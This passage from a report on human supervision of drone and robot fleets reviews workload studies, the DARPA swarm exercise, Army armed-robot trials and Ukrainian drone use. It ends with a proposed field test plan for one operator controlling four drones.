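Several of these experiments measured both workload and performance, and the two often did not change together. The workload scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Help | Setting | Workload without and with help | Performance with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising agent, six drones | Search and rescue | 58.9, then 57.5 | More targets found |
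| NASA assistant, four drones | Wildfire | 22.4, then 20.9 | Far fewer missed events |
| Computer chooses the robot, eight robots | Search and rescue | Lower with help | No significant change |
| Eye-tracking aid, three drones | Simulated combat | Not rated | Higher score |
| Language-model assistant, one drone | Disaster triage | 2.5, then 1.6 | Not measured |

The NASA pilots rated their workload almost the same with and without the assistant, although most of them missed the battery fault without it. Workload ratings can be low because operators spend no effort on a fault they haven't noticed. They can also fall because operators have stopped making the decisions, for example by approving every recommendation without reading it. Extra effort may be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions.

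Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, tried to measure this trade-off with a single number. Two teams of 14 US soldiers each carried out ten simulated combat missions over five days, half of them with a decision aid. Each team had two squads of seven, and each squad ran one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. The aid told soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a play, and a tool let them pass tasks to one another.

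Their measure, cognitive efficiency, is performance minus workload, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. They measured performance by the length of the mission. Efficiency was significantly higher with the aid. It rose from −0.70 to 0.00 in the team whose members knew each other less well, and from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other. Drivers and gunners gained more than commanders, who still had to judge each suggestion before passing it on.

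The combined score can't support Mullins and Fiore's conclusion that the aid improved team performance by more than any added workload. A mission one standard deviation faster than average, with average workload, scores 1, but so does a mission of average length with workload one standard deviation below average, in which performance did not improve. Mission length is also a doubtful measure of success in combat, since a squad can finish sooner by searching less carefully. And because everyone in a team shares the same mission time, the soldiers' 280 scores rest on only 20 missions.

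A study can separate workload from the quality of decisions by recording them independently:

- **Decisions:** Researchers fix the correct response to each event beforehand and count a missed event as an error.
- **Bad advice:** In some runs the assistance gives wrong advice, to show whether operators still judge it.
- **Awareness:** Operators answer factual questions with the display hidden, as in *FleetScape*, so that they can't look up the answers.
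- **Workload:** The researchers publish operators' ratings separately from the decision scores, and not only as part of a combined figure.

The same operators should do comparable runs with and without help, at more than one task load. If workload ratings fall and decisions stay equally good, the help has freed some of the operators' capacity, which a harder run can confirm. If workload ratings fall and operators accept more wrong advice, the help has made the job easier by reducing what the operators contribute.

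### Two kinds of help for four drones under attack

Suppose a unit can add only one kind of help to its control station. It could add an alert that immediately identifies drones in trouble, or a play that sends any selected drones to a safe area with one order.

As a rough guide, after the weather turned, pilots in the NASA trial took 33.5 seconds to order a play with the assistant and 66.8 seconds without it. If choosing and sending the play accounts for about ten seconds, noticing the problem takes roughly 25 seconds with an alert and 55 without. As in the earlier examples, rerouting a drone by hand takes 30 seconds. A drone is likely to be lost unless it gets a new order within 90 seconds of the attack.

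In the first attack, one launcher threatens all four drones, and they should all withdraw. In the second, each drone has a different problem, so the play does not help.

| Help | Same threat: average time to a new order | Same threat: orders in time | Different problems: average time to a new order | Different problems: orders in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 s | 1 of 4 | 130 s | 1 of 4 |
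| Alert | 100 s | 2 of 4 | 100 s | 2 of 4 |
| Play | 65 s | 4 of 4 | 130 s | 1 of 4 |
| Both | 35 s | 4 of 4 | 100 s | 2 of 4 |

When most attacks threaten all the drones in the same way, the play's advantage depends on how often the operator notices the attacks. The table assumes she always does, but half of the NASA pilots did nothing about the weather when they had no assistant. If she misses half of the attacks, the play saves an average of two drones per attack, the same as the alert, even if every attack calls for the same response from all four drones. If she notices four attacks in five, the play saves more drones than the alert only when over half of the attacks call for the same response from all four. If she notices every attack, that share falls to a third.

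These figures don't account for errors. A false alert wastes a few seconds, but a badly chosen play can pull all four drones off a target at once, so the operator must be able to exclude a drone before sending the order. An operator under fire may also be more watchful than a pilot over a wildfire, or much busier. The unit can replace the assumed shares with its own by running simulator sessions without either kind of help and counting how many attacks its operators miss and how many attacks would have suited a single order.

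## Testing the crew in field exercises and in war

Most of the experiments described so far took place indoors, with working displays and steady connections. In the field, radios fail, batteries run out, the weather worsens and colleagues interrupt. The best-known field test also used the most robots.

### One commander and about 100 robots

In November 2021 DARPA held the last exercise of its Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training in urban combat. A team under the contractor Raytheon BBN brought small commercial drones and ground robots that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. One swarm commander at a time directed them all. The robots searched the town for clues to the location of an important target, then had to find and secure it. Printed codes on walls and boxes, readable by the robots' cameras, represented enemies, bombs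 and civilians. Some could disable a robot over Bluetooth, and it then had to go to a simulated medic or back to the launch area.

The commander worked in a cold concrete-block room with no view of the town, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the streets, like a sand table. Hand controllers turned and enlarged the model. Robots on the same task appeared in the same colour, and the commander could point at one to see its battery level, radio link and current task. Panels on either side listed the tasks under way and the known threats. Sounds signalled a new threat or the loss of a robot, and a synthetic voice reported failed tasks.

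The commander gave orders by choosing preset tactics, such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. For each tactic, the commander could choose individual robots or a group, or let the software pick nearby robots with the right equipment. The robots planned their own routes and could swap places when a battery ran low. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan divided into phases. The commander could start a whole phase with one virtual button, sending robots across part of the town.

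### What overloaded the commanders

The workload algorithm described earlier produced an estimate every five seconds. Across 12 shifts, Adams and colleagues collected 12,181 usable estimates and classed 377 of them as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. That is 3.1% of all estimates. The 3.2% they report is the ratio of overload to normal estimates. The estimates crossed the overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts and never stayed above it for more than four minutes and 15 seconds.

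Overload came in clusters. On November 16, senior visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. During the visit, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. Robots blocked one another's paths soon after launch. The commander would normally have let them sort this out, but because visitors were watching, the commander wrote extra orders to get them moving. The highest estimate, 70 out of 100, came seven minutes in, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or were casualties. The longest overload that day came after the visitors had left, while the commander was counting the robots still at work and those that needed new batteries.

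The next day the mobile network kept failing, and the wind gusted to 28 miles per hour. The longest overload of the exercise occurred while the commander tried to send orders through a system that had just restarted, when only 30 simulated robots were in use. About half an hour later, more than 100 simulated robots were at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed normal. When the team switched back to real robots, some older drones began falling out of the sky. The display was not receiving the robots' positions, so the commander could not order the drones home until the data came back.

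The shifts also show little connection between the size of the fleet and overload:

| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in the overload range |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11, 1 p.m. | A | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| November 11, 3 p.m. | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| November 13 | A | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| November 14 | A | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| November 16 | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
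| November 18, 10 a.m. | B | 27 real | 2.3% |

The highest share came in a shift with 26 simulated robots, which the team ran from a hotel conference room because of rain. That figure is doubtful because the sensors recorded no speech that day and commander A's workload ratings were lower than in the earlier shift with 80. Even so, these shifts offer little evidence that more robots meant more overload.

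The commanders attributed their workload to other causes. Commander A felt "red lined" when the software could not choose robots reliably. In one shift it assigned both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff in the launch area. At another point the positions on the map were at least half a minute old, and the commander said, "We were flying blind." Both commanders also found that talking to colleagues outside the headset added to their workload, especially when one colleague kept switching between asking for information and giving new tasks.

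### What "one person can supervise 100 robots" means

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. On November 16, the commander sent out 74 real robots in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated ones, the total came to 103 different vehicles, but they were not all active at once, and simulated enemies quickly knocked out many of them. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a figure of up to 250 vehicles simultaneously. Adams and colleagues describe the last shift of the final exercise as the largest, with 190 vehicles, 50 of them simulated. Two commanders shared the work in that shift and sent out 110 vehicles.

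If the commander on November 16 had divided the two-hour shift equally among 103 vehicles, each would have had about 70 seconds of attention. Instead, the commander directed groups and could accept losing cheap robots, so the exercise did not test fan-out in the usual sense. Someone supervising four armed drones cannot treat them that way.

Other people did much of the work. Drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and team members changed them by hand. One person walked through the launch area with a device that revived knocked-out drones, others watched for safety, and another ran the software that passed on orders. A team leader told the commander what to do next. Adams and colleagues show that one person can give the orders for a swarm, but a unit would need many more people to keep it running.

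The two commanders were also exceptionally well prepared, as both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Soldiers with a few weeks of training would probably find the job harder, and two people are too few to show how much operators differ.

The workload estimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The team trained the algorithm on people supervising one simulated aircraft and took the overload threshold from the same line of research. The estimates never fell into the underload range, but this does not show that the commanders were never bored, because the team used a constant for visual load, which makes low totals less likely.

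The mock enemy was easier to identify than a real one. When a camera read a code, the software looked up exactly what it represented, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred shape was a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with recognition errors might raise the commander's workload. They tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the robots often lost contact. They report that the commanders completed their missions but publish no mission scores, so readers can't tell whether the quality of decisions fell when workload peaked.

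The exercise shows that a well-trained person can launch and redirect a large group of robots for two or three hours if the plan is ready beforehand and the software chooses the vehicles. When either condition failed, the commander went back to handling robots one at a time, and the size of the swarm became a problem.

### Army crews with armed robots

The US Army's trials with armed ground robots had far fewer robots per person. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a week on a firing range at Fort Benning in October 2018. Each five-person crew rode in one Humvee and controlled a second, which was unmanned and armed. One person drove, one commanded, one found targets with a long-range sight, one steered the robot and one aimed its weapon. There were two crews, one of soldiers and one of Marines, with an engineer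 driving for both.

Neither crew reported having too much information, and both asked for more. The person steering the robot often had too little to do. That is unsurprising with five people to one robot, on a range where targets appeared in a set sequence of seven engagements. These results don't show whether the crew could have handled two robots or an ambush.

Losing the connection to the robot damaged the crews' trust, and they felt unsafe around the weapon because it was unreliable. It jumped when the gunner armed it, misfired, and once kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Only one of 14 scored runs had no logged fault or other problem. The crews asked to practise failures such as a lost connection before meeting them on the range, and warned that repeating a single scenario could make them overconfident.

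In the summer of 2020, the Army tried a larger arrangement at Fort Carson, Colorado. Two crewed control vehicles directed four M113 armoured carriers that stood in for future robots (Roque, 2020, Janes). *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 soldiers, four who crewed the control vehicles and eight who drove the robots and fired their weapons. That is three soldiers per robot, while Army researchers expect future units to have less than one per system.

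Each robot's crew fired in seven engagements, and a score of 70 out of 100 counted as a pass. The four crews passed 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, which took too long to identify and hit targets.

The soldiers earned passing scores but did not trust the robots much. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who drove the robots rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 and their autonomous abilities at 1.4. The gunners rated them at 3.5 and 2.0. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training. Technical faults and a low speed limit in autonomous mode justified their reluctance. The passing scores therefore show that soldiers can fight with a remotely controlled robot, but not that the software reduced their workload.

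Brewer and colleagues found that gunners rated the self-driving poorly although they had never used it, which matters to anyone who uses trust questionnaires. They suspect that the gunners picked up the opinion from the drivers sitting beside them. If so, one operator's bad experience could discourage a whole crew from calling on assistance.

A larger trial followed in 2022 in the heat and dust of Fort Hood, Texas. According to the U.S. Army's *1–7 Cav Support Army Senior Leaders With Robotic Vehicles’ Decision Making* (2022), the aim was to gather data and soldiers' feedback for decisions about what to buy.

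### What Ukrainian operators do in 2026

The war in Ukraine tests whether one operator can control many drones while an enemy jams and shoots at them. In the clearest official example, the defence ministry says group control of cargo drones helped one battalion, Da Vinci's Wolves, double its deliveries over a month. According to UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*, the operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator sees them all on one screen, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only for the last minutes of each flight.

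In its account, the ministry does not give the number of drones per operator, whether the battalion also received more drones that month, or how much of the gain came from resistance to jamming, so the doubling is weak evidence about supervision.

How many drones one operator can handle depends on when they arrive, because the operator has to control the last minutes of each flight manually. Suppose this takes three minutes per drone. If six drones arrive together, the last one has to circle for 15 minutes, probably within range of enemy fire. If they take off three minutes apart and keep their spacing, none has to wait. One operator can then handle a long stream of drones, but can still control only one at a time in the last minutes of flight.

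Attack drones are further from this kind of control. blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), which draws on AFP reporting, describes a few operators controlling dozens or hundreds of attack drones at once as a future possibility. It reports that in May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who directs the defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were still in a test phase. It also reports that Andriy Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of the armed forces, said that projects existed but not on a large scale, and that mass use was possible in the coming years.

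The makers claim more than the officials do. Alex Fink, chief executive of Swarmer, says that Ukrainian forces have used its swarm software in combat since April 2024. He says the software sends several drones to an area by itself, and then either pilots carry out the attacks by hand or operators choose the targets and the drones attack on their own. Fink does not want the software to judge which targets matter. Yaroslav Azhniuk, who heads another drone-autonomy company, The Fourth Law, calls swarms "completely overrated". The two men sell competing ideas of what drones need, so neither is neutral.

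A person therefore still marks the area, chooses the target and, in many cases, flies the final approach. None of these accounts gives a tested figure for how many drones one operator can supervise under fire.

Better figures could come from the records crews already keep. Early in 2026 Ukraine introduced Mission Control, a system where drone crews enter the type of drone, launch site, route and task for each mission. According to Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026), the software turns these entries into reports and feeds them into a ranking that awards units points for verified kills and gives the best performers priority for new equipment. If crews also entered how many drones each operator had in the air, commanders could compare losses and successes across thousands of real missions. But the ranking could distort these records, since crews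 competing for points may be less careful about logging a drone they lost through inattention.

### Why people behave differently outside the simulator

A simulator trial can produce accurate scores even when people reach them differently than they would in the field. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, had 28 people guard computer servers in two campus buildings with two patrol robots. Half walked through the real buildings, and half moved through a copy on a screen. Everyone did three 15-minute sessions, answering alerts about intruders and keeping the servers from overheating.

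Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. In the last session, people in the real buildings rated their workload higher (70 against 58 out of 100), largely because of the walking. Those at the screen rated mental demand higher. Most people in the real buildings stayed in the monitoring room and watched the cameras, and some wanted to see an intruder for themselves before relying on an alert. One called the robots "glorified security cameras". People at the screen patrolled more and spoke of the robots as assistants.

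Dallas and colleagues call such simulations a "high-fidelity proxy" for performance. The similar scores are weak support for this claim, because an experiment with 14 people in each group could easily have missed a moderate difference. Some of the change in strategy may also have come from the screen version's slow walking speed, which many participants complained about.

A drone supervisor works at a screen in both exercises and combat, so the difference in physical effort would be smaller. How carefully operators check the software's work matters more. If they check more carefully when real drones are at risk, every task takes longer than it did in the simulator. With six simultaneous events handled one at a time, an extra ten seconds per task would make the last event wait 50 seconds longer.

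The Wingman crews' scores fell at another step towards reality. On October 25, 2018, Schaefer and colleagues scored both crews on the same range with an empty weapon and with live ammunition:

| Score out of 700 | Empty weapon | Live ammunition |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 677 | 563 |
| Marines | 579 | 327 |

A safety rule kept the robot stationary in the live runs, which should have made them easier in one way, but the weapon jumped as a gunner was pulling the trigger, and screens froze. The simulator had also led the crews to expect software that swung the weapon towards a target. They liked and wanted it, but engineers had not activated it on the real vehicle. Training simulators should reproduce both how assistance works in the field and how it fails.

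### A test plan for one operator and four drones

Suppose the arrangement of four drones per operator passed the simulator trial described earlier, with no drone waiting more than 90 seconds in any burst. The unit next tests it in a training area with simulated weapons.

The unit picks six soldiers who will do the job and had no part in developing the software. They practise until their scores stop rising. The Wingman soldiers' scores rose from 519 on the first day to 672 two days later, then stayed at about that level. The unit also lists everyone else the drones need, such as people to change batteries and repair links. If anyone not on the list steps in, the unit counts it as a call for help, so it learns how many people the arrangement actually needs.

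Each operator faces the following conditions at times that only the test staff know. The pass marks are examples, and a commander would set the actual ones based on the mission.

| Condition | How the staff create it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | One threat affects all four drones within ten seconds, or each drone has a different problem | Every drone has a suitable order within 90 seconds |
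| Lost link | Two drones go silent for two minutes; in another run, the map is 30 seconds late | The operator reports the fault within 30 seconds and orders no strike from old positions |
| Wrong recommendations | One in ten is wrong, including some strikes on simulated civilians | The operator approves no wrong strike and rejects at most one in ten correct recommendations |
| Failed assistance | The software stops in the middle of a burst | The operator loses no drone |
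| Tiredness | The staff repeat comparable events in the first and last hours of a 12-hour duty period | The same marks apply in both |

Exercises should test a late map in a separate run because it can look normal. If the map is 30 seconds late, a drone flying at 15 metres per second is 450 metres from its displayed position. Exercises should also compare decisions at different levels of fatigue, because the DARPA exercise recorded fatigue without testing its effect. Commander B's fatigue rating rose from 2 to 5 out of 7 during the two-hour shift on November 16, but there were no decision scores to compare with it.

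**Number of events.** A clean record over a few bursts proves little. If an operator fails a burst with probability p, the chance of passing n bursts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The unit can find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in 20:

| Bursts without a failure | Failure rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

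Six operators with five bursts each give 30 bursts. If one of the 30 fails, the highest failure rate that the unit cannot rule out rises to about 15%. This calculation treats the bursts as independent, but one weak operator could account for most of the failures, so the unit should also look at each operator's results separately.

The same arithmetic applies to wrong recommendations. If each of six operators sees six recommendations for wrong strikes and rejects them all, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be 8%. The West Point cadets described earlier followed wrong advice at about that rate. A unit that needs more certainty about strike decisions can test them in the simulator, where extra cases are easy to add, and use the field exercise to check that operators take about as long over each decision as they do in the simulator.

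**Record of calls for help.** For every use of assistance, the control station logs:

- the time and the number of drones waiting;
- who started it: the operator, the operator after a prompt, or the system;
- the task that the software took over, and when the operator took it back;
- what the software recommended, and whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected it.

The staff also log the operator's requests to other people, which the control station cannot record. They mark the moments when several drones were waiting and the operator did not ask for help, since a log of calls alone would leave out the operators who never call.

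After each run, operators explain the recommendations they rejected. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording rejections and the reasons for them, because approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when operators approve out of habit. The planted errors help to separate these two causes, since an operator who approves nearly everything, including the errors, has stopped checking.

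The commander writes down the pass marks and the consequences of failure before the first run. After the Fort Carson trial, Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, one of the programme's leaders, said, "This experiment was 100% successful because we learned." That is a fair standard for early research, but a trial needs a possible failing result to settle how many drones to give one person. If operators fail only when each drone has a different problem, the unit can bring in a second operator for those moments and repeat the bursts. If they fail when tired, it can shorten the shift. If they approve wrong strikes, it should remove that recommendation or slow down the approval rather than rely on reminders to be careful.

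Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a memory can change its behaviour without a software update, so old test results may no longer describe it. The unit should therefore set an expiry date for a pass. It should also repeat at least the tests with bursts and wrong recommendations after every update or change of operators.
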